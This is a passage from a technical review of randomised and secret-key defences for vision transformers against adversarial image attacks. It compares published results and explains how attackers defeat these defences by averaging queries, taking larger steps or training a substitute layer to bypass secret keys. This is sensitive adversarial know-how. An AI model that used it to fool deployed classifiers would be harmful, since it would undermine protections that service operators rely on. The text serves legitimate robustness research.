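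Square Attack is also vulnerable to randomness in the model's outputs, because it stores the lowest margin seen so far and accepts a new square only if it beats that record. On a randomised model, the record may be low only because of noise. If 100 queries return margins that differ only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the lowest will on average be 0.05 below the true value. A square that really improves the attack by 0.002 will then seldom beat the record, and the search stalls.

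The noise affects ordinary users much less than attackers, because most ordinary images are far from the boundary between two classes. Byun and colleagues found that their noise changed the predicted label of 2.1% of clean images, compared with about a quarter of the images submitted during four decision-based attacks, which work close to the boundary. On ImageNet, the noise lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 75.5%. Across six attacks with 20,000 queries per image, the noise lowered the average success rate from 87.9% to 10.0%.

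### Three defences for vision transformers

Gu and colleagues wanted to get the same effect from randomness that only a transformer can easily handle. In patch permutation, the model shuffles positional embeddings once per prediction, before the first attention block. At the lowest setting of 1%, or about two of the 196 patches, it can only swap one of 19,110 possible pairs.

Patch dropping removes each patch independently at random, so the number of missing patches varies between predictions. At the highest rate, 10%, the number removed averages 19.6 and is usually between 15 and 24. The removed patches are absent from all later blocks.

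At a drop rate of 1%, the model drops about two patches on average, and in 14% of predictions it drops none. This gives an attacker an opening that Gaussian noise does not. Someone who submitted the same image 20 times would have a 79% chance of seeing the undisturbed score at least twice, while other exact scores would rarely repeat. The most frequent score would therefore often be the one an undefended model gives. At 10%, the chance of dropping no patches is about one in a billion, so this method no longer works.

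The third defence, attention perturbation, keeps all the patches and deletes random entries from their queries and keys. In ViT-Base, each query and key in a head has 64 entries, so a rate of 10% would remove about six from each. The deletions change the weights the head gives to the values it averages, but not the values themselves.

### Results on ImageNet

Gu and colleagues added the defences to models already trained on ImageNet, without retraining them. They measured clean accuracy on the whole validation set and the attack failure rate on 1,000 images from it. For comparison, they also tested small pixel noise, random resizing and padding (which attackers with full access to a model had already defeated), and parametric noise injection. The original version of parametric noise injection learns during adversarial training how much noise to add, but they added untrained noise to every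 layer so that all the defences would need equally little computation.

The table gives clean accuracy followed by the failure rate of Square Attack.

| Defence | ViT-small | ViT-tiny | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.40% / 1.2% | 75.48% / 0.9% | 75.86% / 0.7% |
| Small pixel noise | 81.38% / 72.0% | 75.18% / 41.1% | 75.79% / 36.2% |
| Parametric noise | 81.40% / 33.5% | 74.81% / 72.2% | 75.84% / 32.3% |
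| Resizing and padding | 80.97% / 89.5% | 74.19% / 63.2% | 75.22% / 78.5% |
| Patch permutation | 81.40% / 92.6% | 75.48% / 64.2% | – |
| Patch dropping | 81.39% / 90.6% | 75.09% / 70.0% | – |
| Attention perturbation | 80.98% / 95.4% | 74.55% / 72.1% | – |

On ViT-small, permutation clearly outperforms pixel noise, with an attack failure rate 20 points higher and nearly the same clean accuracy. Its lead over dropping is only two points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 1,000 images. Attention perturbation stops the most attacks but lowers clean accuracy by 0.4 points.

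With permutation, the model's clean accuracy matches the undefended model's to two decimal places, a difference of at most about five images in 50,000. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, shuffling 27% of the patches lowered a similar model's accuracy by 44 points, so the setting in this table was probably near the low end of the range. Such a mild shuffle stopped many attacks, which suggests that the attack method was easy to disrupt.

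The ranking is different on the smaller ViT-tiny. Permutation again does not reduce accuracy, but parametric noise, attention perturbation and dropping all have higher failure rates. Parametric noise beats attention perturbation on both measures. The defences in the table reduce accuracy by different amounts, so it is hard to tell from a single row which method is best. Gu and colleagues therefore plotted each defence at several strengths and concluded that their three methods offer the better trade-off overall, including on larger vision transformers and on the variants DeiT, CaiT and Swin. They tested Swin without patch dropping.

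They also tried shuffling patches in a ResNet and report, without giving figures, that it did not work well. They suspect that the adversarial pattern inside a patch is local and remains effective after the patch moves. This cannot fully explain the result, because the pattern also stays inside its patch in a vision transformer. Shuffling may work better in a transformer because moving a patch changes its positional embedding, and therefore how it interacts with all the other patches from the first block onwards.

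Fine-tuning ViT-small with the defence switched on gave the highest attack failure rate in the paper, 98.4%, with a clean accuracy of 81.4%. This is a little surprising, since a model trained to cope with the randomness should also give the attacker steadier scores. Gu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning recovers clean accuracy, which allows more randomness for the same overall loss of accuracy.

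The defences are much less effective against decision-based attacks. Gu and colleagues tested HopSkipJump, which estimates the direction of the class boundary from labels alone, and GeoDA, which treats the boundary near an image as flat. In their plots, across all six defences, HopSkipJump fails roughly 30% to 60% of the time and GeoDA roughly 50% to 60%, while Square Attack's failure rates are mostly above 90%. Square Attack also had the shortest run of the three. HopSkipJump ran for 20 rounds with at least 100 queries each, and GeoDA for up to 4,000 iterations.

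### One hundred steps

The Square Attack settings in the paper's supplement differ greatly from those Andriushchenko and colleagues used on ImageNet when they introduced the attack.

| Setting | Gu and colleagues | Andriushchenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of steps | 100 | 10,000 |
| Largest change to a colour value (scale 0 to 1) | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Share of the image in the first square | 80% | 5% |

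One hundred steps are enough to defeat most undefended models. Andriushchenko and colleagues needed 73 queries on average for a ResNet-50, and half of their successful attacks took 11 or fewer. But on a randomised model, 100 queries would be too few to judge even one direction in the worked example. The test shows that the defences stop a quick attack, which is useful, but it doesn't show whether they would stop a longer one.

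More steps alone do not always help the attacker. In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) tested pixel noise on a vision transformer against attacks allowed the full 10,000 queries. The noise lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 79.2% to 78.3%. Under Square Attack, the model still classified 58.1% of images correctly, apparently counted over all images, while the undefended model classified none correctly. The attack failed on about three quarters of the images that the model first got right, similar to the 72.0% that Gu and colleagues found for pixel noise on ViT-small after 100 steps. NES gained more from the longer search, with accuracy falling from 70.8% after 1,000 queries to 51.4% after 10,000.

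Convolutional networks seem to be easier targets. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), Square Attack succeeded on 83.5% of images against a ResNet-50 with pixel noise, using 1,000 queries and a budget of 0.05. It had succeeded on 63.8% in the shorter test by Gu and colleagues. On a ViT-B/16, the same noise reduced the success rate of Bandits, which estimates gradients by reusing information from earlier steps, from 76.5% to 25.1%.

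Part of the gap between the architectures may come from the attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose stripes and squares for Square Attack because convolutional networks are particularly sensitive to them, so comparisons based on it may overstate the relative robustness of transformers. The attack still clearly works on undefended transformers.

### Larger steps

An attacker who suspects that the model is random can simply take larger steps, so that the true change in the margin stands out from the noise. Nguyen and colleagues analysed how often noise leads a random search to the wrong decision, meaning that the attacker keeps a harmful change or rejects a useful one. Let ν be the standard deviation of the defender's pixel noise and μ that of the attacker's random step. If the model is close to linear over such short distances, their analysis implies an error probability of

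$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\nu}{\mu}\right).$$

| Defender's noise relative to the attacker's step | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 4.5% |
| Equal | 30% |
| Ten times | 48% |

The attacker can never do worse than 50%, so beyond some point more noise adds almost no protection, while clean accuracy keeps falling.

Qin and colleagues arrived at the same ratio by a different method. They proved an upper bound on the number of queries that a gradient-estimating attack needs, and the bound grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)². They took this to mean that a large ratio makes the defence effective. An upper bound doesn't quite establish that, because the attack could need far fewer queries than the bound. Their bound on the chance of misleading a random search has the same limitation. Support for the ratio therefore comes mainly from Nguyen's approximation and from experiments.

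When Qin and colleagues set both the noise and the attacker's step to 0.01, the NES attack almost never failed on CIFAR-10. They wrote that Byun and colleagues had overestimated how well small noise defends a model because they had not considered larger steps. But an attacker cannot keep enlarging the step, because a finite difference over a long distance estimates the local slope poorly. On ImageNet, raising the step from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

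The same tactic works against transformers. Nguyen and colleagues ran Square Attack on a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and defended with pixel noise. Accuracy under attack fell from 69.3% to 47.1% when they raised the setting for square size from 0.1 to 0.3. The large first squares in the test by Gu and colleagues were therefore not necessarily a handicap, and the test's limit of 100 steps is a more serious problem.

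### The price of averaging

An attacker can also submit each image several times and average the answers, which is the query-only version of expectation over transformation. Gu and colleagues report no experiment on this, but they argue that it would not work well. They reason that models are highly non-linear, so the averaged answers would still give wrong gradients, and that averaging takes many queries, which attackers want to avoid.

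The first reason comes from Byun and colleagues, who point out that the average output under noise need not equal the output without noise. Their example is the function *F*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*x*, the sum of the squared pixel values. With noise η of standard deviation σ on each of *d* pixel values,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[F(x+\eta)\right] = x^\top x + d\sigma^2 .$$

At *x* = 0 the true value is 0, but the average is about 15 for a 224 by 224 colour image with σ = 0.01. This large error is the same at every *x*, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one average from another, and the estimated gradient is exactly right.

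In the second example, a single unit that outputs zero for negative inputs, the randomness does change the slope near the point where the unit switches on. It is doubtful that this change protects the model, because the attacker has to fool the model with the randomness on, and the averaged answers show how the model behaves in that state.

The second reason, the number of queries an attack needs, has to be tested by experiment. Qin and colleagues ran seven attacks on an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, defended with pixel noise of 0.02. They allowed 10,000 queries per image in total, so an attacker who averaged ten outputs per point could try only 1,000 points. The table shows the failure rates for six of the attacks.

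| Attack | No averaging | 5 answers averaged | 10 answers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |
| SignHunter | 53.2% | 45.6% | 43.1% |
| Bandits | 60.4% | 52.3% | 49.0% |
| SimBA | 89.1% | 87.8% | 86.9% |
| NES | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| ZO-signSGD | 82.5% | 84.2% | 86.1% |

Averaging halved the failure rate of Square Attack with no increase in the budget. Successful attacks still took only 328 queries on average with ten answers per point, up from 93 without averaging.

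NES and ZO-signSGD did slightly worse with averaging. Qin and colleagues suggest that the loss of steps outweighed the gain in precision. A likely reason is that these attacks already average over many random directions at each step, which cancels some of the noise. With ten times the budget, averaging did help NES, but its failure rate only fell from 76.2% to 69.1%. Qin and colleagues concluded that averaging has a limited effect on their defence, which is fair for attacks that estimate gradients but not for Square Attack.

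Nguyen and colleagues found a larger effect. They attacked VGG19, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, with pixel noise as the defence. After 10,000 queries of ordinary Square Attack, the network still classified 27.1% of images correctly. When the attacker used the same number of queries but averaged the results in groups of ten, accuracy fell to 3.2%. Nguyen and colleagues' own defence, which adds the noise to values inside the network, did better, but averaging still reduced its accuracy from 58.4% to 23.1%.

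Attackers who see only labels average by majority vote, which requires far more queries. Byun and colleagues tested this with HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10. The table compares success rates at equal total numbers of queries, using their best averaging result for each total.

| Total queries per image | No averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% (5 answers) |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% (5 answers) |
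| 100,000 | 30.1% | 34.9% (10 answers) |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | 46.6% (20 answers) |

At 10,000 queries, averaging several answers per point does worse than not averaging at the same budget, as Byun and colleagues stress. The two approaches are level at 50,000 queries, and beyond that averaging does increasingly better. Without it, the attack hardly improves however long it runs. Even so, 200,000 queries per image is a lot, given that the undefended network was fooled in 89.2% of cases after 5,000. Averaging did little for some other attacks. With 100,000 queries and ten answers per point, GeoDA succeeded on only 12.2% of images.

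None of these tests involved patch permutation or dropping, and the averaging tests used convolutional networks. But the arithmetic of averaging is the same for any randomness that the model draws afresh for each query. Its effectiveness depends on how much the scores vary randomly compared with the changes that the attacker's steps produce, and Gu and colleagues did not measure this variation. Averaging ten answers at each of their 100 steps would have been much more informative than the argument, and would have taken 1,000 queries, a tenth of the number usually allowed for Square Attack.

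Sending many queries also increases an attacker's risk of being detected. Byun and colleagues note that many similar images may look suspicious to an administrator, and some defences store past queries to detect such patterns. A randomised model that forces attackers to send ten or a hundred times as many images gives these defences more queries in which to find a pattern.

### Noise and adversarial training against tuned attacks

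Qin and colleagues also compared several defences under stronger attacks, using the step size and amount of averaging that worked best for each attack. The results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet show how much protection remains when the attacker adapts. The last three columns are failure rates.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandits | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
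| Pixel noise (0.02) | 73.0% | 24.5% | 53.6% | 10.1% |
| Fine-tuning and pixel noise (0.05) | 71.2% | 42.1% | 60.3% | 14.6% |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 41.6% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training and pixel noise (0.05) | 58.2% | 86.4% | 81.0% | 38.6% |

Against the tuned Square Attack, noise protected about one image in ten. Adversarial training protected only about one in six and reduced clean accuracy by 13 points, so noise doesn't compare badly when the loss of clean accuracy is taken into account. Combining the two protected far more images than either method alone. A plausible reason is that adversarial training leaves fewer adversarial examples within the perturbation budget, and noise makes the remaining ones harder to find.

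Fine-tuning the model on noisy images allowed the defender to use two and a half times as much noise. The failure rates rose for all three attacks, which is consistent with Gu and colleagues' explanation of their own fine-tuning result. But the gain against Square Attack was only 4.5 points, and clean accuracy fell by almost two points. A failure rate of 98.4% for a fine-tuned vision transformer is therefore hard to interpret without results from a tuned attack as well.

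### Hiding adversarial examples

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the noise is small enough for the defended model's average output to equal the original model's output. They also count an attack as successful only if the altered image fools the defended model on average. Under these assumptions, every adversarial example for the original model is also one for the defended model, so the defence works only by making these examples harder to find.

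The assumption is only approximately true, and stronger randomness may move the class boundary. But the assumption fits defences that barely affect clean accuracy, including the mildest settings of patch permutation.

Some recent defences leave every predicted label unchanged. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) multiply all of a model's raw scores by the same random number before converting them to probabilities. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so clean accuracy does not change, but the margins that a score-based attacker sees become unreliable. Dashtbani et al. acknowledge that the method does nothing against an attacker who uses only labels.

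Dashtbani and colleagues prefer randomness to fixed distortions because an attacker can learn a fixed pattern. They demonstrate this on an earlier defence called AAA, which distorts the reported scores into a wave so that the attacker gets stuck in false minima. Their Pendulum attack escapes these minima by reversing direction whenever progress stops, which raised success rates by more than 35%.

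Javeri and colleagues, whose group includes one of the same researchers, draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that averaging removes random variation but cannot remove a consistent bias. Their defence uses no randomness and alters the reported probabilities to point the attacker in a misleading direction. On 1,000 ImageNet images with a ViT-B/16, Square Attack with ten answers averaged succeeded on 36.2% of images against random scaling and on 24.0% against the fixed bias. Pendulum raised the success rate against the fixed bias to 30.1%. The bias also distorts the probabilities about five times as much as pixel noise does, which matters to anyone who relies on them. Their comparison does not include patch permutation or dropping.

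If adversarial examples still exist under input noise, an attacker who knows better where to search should find them. Byun and colleagues tested this with the Subspace attack, which uses gradients from substitute models to choose which directions to query. Against an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it succeeded on every image within 10,000 queries. With pixel noise it succeeded on 61.2%, compared with an average of about 10% for the six attacks without substitutes. The Subspace attack's successes against noise all came within the first 5,000 queries, and another 15,000 added none. Combining adversarial training with noise reduced its success rate to 42.4%, and most of those images were ones the model misclassified before any attack.

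## Experiments with attackers who lack a secret shuffling key

The defender chooses one fixed secret shuffle, called the key, and trains the model to classify images shuffled that way. In *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Iijima, Shiota and Kiya (2024) combined four such models and reported a robust accuracy of 76.3% and a clean accuracy of 98.2% on CIFAR-10. That robustness depends entirely on keeping the keys secret, since a single gradient attack reduced accuracy to 0.3% when the attacker had all four. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind defeated a single-key defence without finding the key.

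### Shuffling the pixels inside a block

*Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) introduced the basic method, block-wise pixel shuffling. The defender divides the image into square blocks and rearranges the colour values within each block, using the same secret order for every block. The blocks stay in place, unlike in patch permutation, which moves whole patches without changing their contents.

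The key (3, 1, 4, 2) reorders the values of a grey block of two by two pixels by putting the third value first, followed by the first, fourth and second. A block with the values 5, 1, 3 and 2 therefore becomes 3, 5, 2, 1. A colour block of four by four pixels has 48 values and about 10⁶¹ possible keys, while one of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 values and about 10¹⁸⁸⁴ keys.

A vision transformer can undo the shuffle in its first layer. Suppose that one entry of a token is a weighted sum of the four pixels, with weights 1, 2, 0 and −1. For the original block the sum is 5 + 2 + 0 − 2 = 5. If the weights are rearranged with the same key, they become 0, 1, −1 and 2, and the sum for the shuffled block is 0 + 5 − 2 + 2 = 5. In general, if *x* is the row of pixel values in a patch, *E* the patch-embedding matrix and *P* the secret permutation,

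$$(xP)(P^\top E) = xE .$$

In *Image and Model Transformation with Secret Key for Vision Transformer* (2022), Kiya, Iijima and colleagues used this to encrypt a trained model without loss of accuracy, using blocks the same size as the model's patches. Smaller blocks that fit evenly into a patch also work, because together they amount to one fixed rearrangement of the patch's pixels.

Convolutional networks have more trouble with shuffled images because their filters cannot give each position in a block its own weight. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on shuffled CIFAR-10 images. Clean accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.8% with 4×4-pixel blocks and to 76.2% with 16×16-pixel blocks, which each cover a quarter of the image.

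Matching the key to the patch grid also limits the security it provides. If the embedding exactly compensates for the key, the encrypted model gives every image the same scores as the original model, so any adversarial example for the original also works on the encrypted one. Protection against transferred examples therefore requires training that makes the two models differ in some other way.

### Bypassing the key

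AprilPyone and Kiya assumed that the attacker knew the algorithm and the model's weights but not the key. They also assumed that the attacker could not see the model's output for a correctly shuffled image, so even their query attacks used a guessed key. The second assumption does not hold for an ordinary public service, where the provider shuffles whatever image a user submits and returns the model's output.

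Attackers without the key tried several methods on CIFAR-10, with blocks four pixels wide. One attacker started with a random permutation and swapped pairs of positions whenever that improved the model's accuracy on a batch of 128 images. The resulting attack succeeded on 3.7% of images. Combining gradients from 30 guessed keys succeeded on 1.7%, and attacking a substitute model trained with another key succeeded on 5.1%.

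Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, the DeepMind group, did not look for the permutation. They put a new linear layer *h* in front of the classifier *f*, froze the classifier's weights θ, and trained the layer's weights ψ on ordinary labelled images:

$$\min_\psi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L\big(f_\theta(h_\psi(x)),\,y\big)\right].$$

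The layer learned to produce inputs the classifier could recognise. The attackers then ran projected gradient descent through the layer and the classifier together and submitted the resulting images to the defended model. The model had a clean accuracy of 97% and a robust accuracy of 0% at a budget of 8/255. Transfer attacks alone had left robust accuracy at 21.2%, so an evaluation without this attack would have made the model seem somewhat robust.

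The attack did not search through the possible keys, so their number gave no protection. A linear layer that applies the same weights to every 4 × 4 colour block has only 48 × 48 = 2,304 weights. Gradient descent can adjust all of them at once, while the earlier key search could only swap two positions at a time. The layer does not have to reproduce the permutation, as long as the classifier works on its output.

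Rusu and colleagues tested a convolutional network, but a vision transformer should be easier to attack. An attacker who has the model's weights could replace the encrypted patch embedding with a new one trained on ordinary images. In ViT-Base, the attacker would have to train about 590,000 of the 86 million weights. None of the experiments on encrypted transformers described below includes this attack.

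Rusu's group also proposed a keyed transformation that a linear layer cannot easily imitate. The transformation fits a small neural network to each image, starting from secret random weights, and passes some of that network's internal values to the classifier. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.1% on clean images and 35.3% under the bypass attacks. The group did not claim that the classifier was robust.

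### Hiding the embedding as well

In *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) accepted that adaptive attacks could bypass the earlier defence, which MaungMaung and Kiya had developed. Their new design kept the patch embeddings and the final classification layers secret as well as the key. The attacker knew the defence mechanism, the training data and the weights of the network's main body.

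The defender prepares five keys and trains a separate embedding layer and classification layer for each. For every prediction, the model picks one key at random, shuffles the image with it and attaches the matching layers to the shared body. The experiments used ConvMixer, a convolutional network that begins with a patch embedding, like a vision transformer.

Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.2% to 71.6%. Accuracy over all images was 64.7% on adversarial examples made with the public, undefended model and 70.1% on those made with a substitute that used a guessed key. Another attack averaged gradients over five guessed keys. It succeeded on 14.8% of the images that the model had first classified correctly, compared with 8.5% for one guessed key.

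Clean accuracy fell by almost nine points, probably because the defenders trained the new layers for only one epoch per key, which was too short for them to adapt fully to the shuffling. The key itself cannot have caused the drop, because the blocks and the patches were both seven pixels wide.

Later that year, the same three researchers fine-tuned a ViT-Base instead. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya, 2023) compares full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, with LoRA, which trains a small correction to selected weight matrices and requires much less computation. The last two columns give accuracy over all images at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

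| Fine-tuning | Block width | Clean accuracy | Attack made on the public model | Attack made on a guessed-key substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, no key | – | 85.1% | 0.0% | – |
| Full | 4 | 83.4% | 78.8% | 81.5% |
| Full | 16 | 82.0% | 78.7% | 79.6% |
| LoRA | 4 | 81.1% | 78.4% | 51.6% |
| LoRA | 16 | 79.7% | 79.0% | 0.7% |

Attacks made with a wrong key almost completely defeated the LoRA model that used 16-pixel blocks. The researchers suspect that its patch embedding had not fully captured the shuffle. This is plausible because the LoRA correction had a rank of only 16, far too low to rearrange 768 rows of weights.

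The fully fine-tuned models resisted both attacks, but it is unclear how much the key contributed. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples between Encrypted Models*, Tanaka, Echizen and Kiya (2022) tested whether adversarial examples transferred between several networks on CIFAR-10. An encrypted ResNet-18 was 70.0% accurate on examples made on another encrypted ResNet-18 with a different key. An ordinary vision transformer, with no key, was 68.9% accurate on examples made on an ordinary ResNet-18. Two models can therefore differ enough, even without a secret key, that many adversarial examples fail to transfer between them. A second ViT-Base fine-tuned without a key would have been a useful comparison in the ImageNet experiment.

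Tanaka and colleagues also found that an attacker can do better without guessing a key. Attacks made on the ordinary ResNet-18 reduced the accuracy of the encrypted version with four-pixel blocks to 2.7%, while attacks made on a substitute encrypted with a guessed key left it at 70.0%. The shuffle was unusually mild because the CIFAR-10 images had been enlarged sevenfold, so each four-pixel block covered less than one original pixel. With 16-pixel blocks, attacks made on the ordinary model still reduced accuracy to 41.8%.

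### Four encrypted transformers and a random choice

The random ensemble of Iijima and colleagues uses complete models instead of a shared body. The defender fine-tunes four copies of a pre-trained vision transformer, each on images shuffled with its own key. To classify an image, the system works as follows:

1. It makes four shuffled copies of the image, one with each key.
2. It runs each copy through the matching model.
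3. It randomly selects three or all four of the outputs.
4. It averages the selected outputs to get the final scores.

Each prediction requires four runs of a vision transformer. Iijima and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture, the defence mechanism, the training data and the publicly available pre-trained models, but not the keys.

The experiments used AutoAttack, a standard suite of three gradient attacks and Square Attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The table gives accuracy over all CIFAR-10 test images at a perturbation budget of 8/255. APGD-ce, one of the gradient attacks, is a version of projected gradient descent that sets its own step size.

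| Model | Clean | APGD-ce | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| One encrypted transformer | 97.7% | 93.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Four, always averaging all outputs | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Four, with random selection | 98.2% | 98.2% | 76.5% | 76.3% |
| Five, with random selection | 98.2% | 98.2% | 80.1% | 79.9% |

The keys made almost no difference to Square Attack, because a model with fixed keys still gives consistent outputs across queries. Only the random selection, a form of fresh randomness like patch permutation, stopped this attack.

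The gradient attacks left the ensembles' accuracy almost unchanged from its clean level. An attacker with useful gradients should do at least as well as one who sees only scores, yet Square Attack, which uses only scores, found adversarial examples for nearly every image when the selection was fixed. The gradient results therefore mainly show that those attacks lacked the right gradients, and they are weak evidence about whether adversarial examples exist.

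The random selection also has unusually few possible outcomes. Four models can give only five different outputs for an image, one from using all four models and four from leaving one out. The average of these five outputs is exactly the output of the ensemble without random selection. If the five are equally likely, an attacker who sees full-precision scores would need about eleven queries on average to collect them all. The attacker could then run Square Attack on the fixed average, and Square Attack reduced accuracy to 1.5% when the ensemble had no random selection. With five models there are 16 possible outputs, and collecting them all would take about 54 queries on average. Iijima and colleagues did not test an attack of this kind.

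On ImageNet, the random ensemble had an accuracy of 79.8% on clean images and 66.3% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. Without random selection, its accuracy under the attack was 7.4%.

Iijima and colleagues compared these figures with RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models based on AutoAttack. The best entries had 93.3% clean and 71.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 78.9% and 59.6% on ImageNet. The ensemble scored higher on all four measures, but the ranked models were tested against an attacker who knows everything about the model. MaungMaung and colleagues had themselves called a direct comparison between key-based defences and adversarial training unfair for this reason.

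### What happens when keys leak

Iijima and colleagues measured accuracy under APGD-ce when the attacker knew some of the four keys.

| Keys known to the attacker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.2% |
| One | 95.7% |
| Two | 27.9% |
| Four | 0.3% |

The ensemble can tolerate one leaked key because the other models outvote the compromised one. An attacker with all four keys faces an ordinary set of undefended transformers, and random selection does little to stop a gradient attack, so the reported robustness would not hold.

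Keeping the keys secret may not be enough either. The 2022 bypass is a counterexample to Iijima and colleagues' claim that adversarial attacks do not break key-based defences unless the keys leak, and their paper does not cite it. Someone who obtained the four fine-tuned models could try to train a new patch embedding for each. The defender would therefore have to guard the weights as closely as the keys, which gives up much of the advantage of a small, replaceable secret.

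Replacing a leaked key is useful only if it involves new training. Kiya and colleagues' method makes it easy to change the key by rearranging the embedding without retraining, but the model's scores for every image stay the same, so all the adversarial examples an attacker has already found continue to work.

### Keyed defences in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has used secret keys for other purposes. *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* (2026) encrypts images and embeddings together to keep the images private. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) uses a key to rearrange a network's internal channels, to hinder attackers who tamper with its weights. The paper disclaims cryptographic secrecy, even though 64 channels allow more than 10⁸⁹ arrangements. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production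 Malware Detection System* (2025) applies one round of the AES cipher to a file's bytes before classification. This greatly reduced the transfer of adversarial files, but the paper does not claim to stop all of them.

*Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) replaces the secret shuffle with ten secret tokens added to the image patches. It trains these tokens to keep the model's features for an attacked image close to those for the original. With a base-size DINOv2 model, accuracy on attacked ImageNet images rose from 0% to 50.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.4% to 83.1%.

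Pulfer and colleagues call their attacks white-box, but the attacker computed the gradients without the secret tokens. Training the tokens took fewer than 200 steps on 1,600 images. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might train similar tokens just as quickly and use them to build a stronger attack. They did not test this attack.

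## Experiments with attackers who know the model's weights

Randomness has so far added little to the robustness of vision transformers against attackers who know the model's weights and account for the defence. ReiT, a transformer with random tokens in its attention layers, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by two percentage points when combined with adversarial training, and by 0.3 points on its own. Papers on several test-time defences report much larger gains, but mostly against attackers who did not know about the defence.

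### A random token in each attention head

In 2024, Gong, Dong and colleagues, in *Random Entangled Tokens for Adversarially Robust Vision Transformer*, introduced the Random entangled image Transformer, or ReiT. For each prediction, an attention head goes through these steps:

1. It draws a random token *r*₁ from a normal distribution.
2. It computes a second token *r*₂, adjusting it in small steps so that the gradients of its output differ from those of *r*₁.
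3. It picks one of the two tokens at random, multiplies it by a strength of 0.1 and appends it to the image tokens.
4. It computes attention with a "local softmax", which normalises only the scores between image tokens and leaves the scores that involve the random token as they are.
5. It discards the random token's own output, so the next layer receives the usual number of tokens.

If *k*ᵣ and *v*ᵣ are the key and value of the random token, the output for the image tokens is

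$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V \;+\; (Q k_r^\top)\,v_r .$$

The first term is the ordinary attention output. The second adds the same random vector *v*ᵣ to every token, multiplied by that token's score against the random token.

In the earlier three-token example, the class token had a value of 1 and an output of 1.575. A random token of 0.1 would add 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to this output. With an ordinary softmax, the random token would instead take 9% of the attention away from the other tokens and lower the output to 1.442. The local softmax therefore allows a much smaller disturbance. But the random token enters the added term twice, as a key and as a value, so doubling its size quadruples the disturbance.

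The second token is meant to make each gradient less useful for predicting the next. Let *Y* be the ordinary output and *R*₁ and *R*₂ the terms that the two random tokens add. Gong and colleagues want the gradients of *Y* + *R*₁ and *Y* + *R*₂ to be as dissimilar as possible. To save computation, they drop the gradient of *Y*, which depends on the image, and minimise only the product of the gradients of *R*₁ and *R*₂. The head can then compute *r*₂ from only its weights and *r*₁.

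This shortcut leaves out the part of the gradient that both versions share. The small loss of clean accuracy suggests that the random terms are small compared with *Y*. If so, the shared part dominates, and a gradient computed with one token is still useful against the other.

Gong and colleagues also point out that a model with 12 blocks of eight heads has 2⁹⁶ combinations of choices. As with patch permutation, the attacker does not need to try them all.

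### Adversarial training provides most of the robustness

Gong and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models for 40 epochs from pre-trained weights, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows the results for a small vision transformer, ViT-S. PGD ran for ten steps. DeepFool and CW are older attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the model.

| Training | ReiT | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack | DeepFool | CW |
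|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 96.57% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.73% | 71.08% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 96.27% | 0.00% | 0.32% | 14.05% | 83.90% |
| Adversarial | No | 86.59% | 51.51% | 47.65% | 0.92% | 76.66% |
| Adversarial | Yes | 86.55% | 52.86% | 49.70% | 26.60% | 79.43% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 47.65%, and ReiT added another 2.05 points. Without adversarial training, ReiT did not stop PGD at all.

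Adversarial training also caused nearly all of the loss in clean accuracy, which was 10 points for ViT-S. Clean accuracy fell from 95.10% to 82.03% for the smaller DeiT-T and from 95.20% to 78.34% for ViT-T. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 85.76% to 59.17% for ViT-S. ReiT usually lowered clean accuracy by another point or less.

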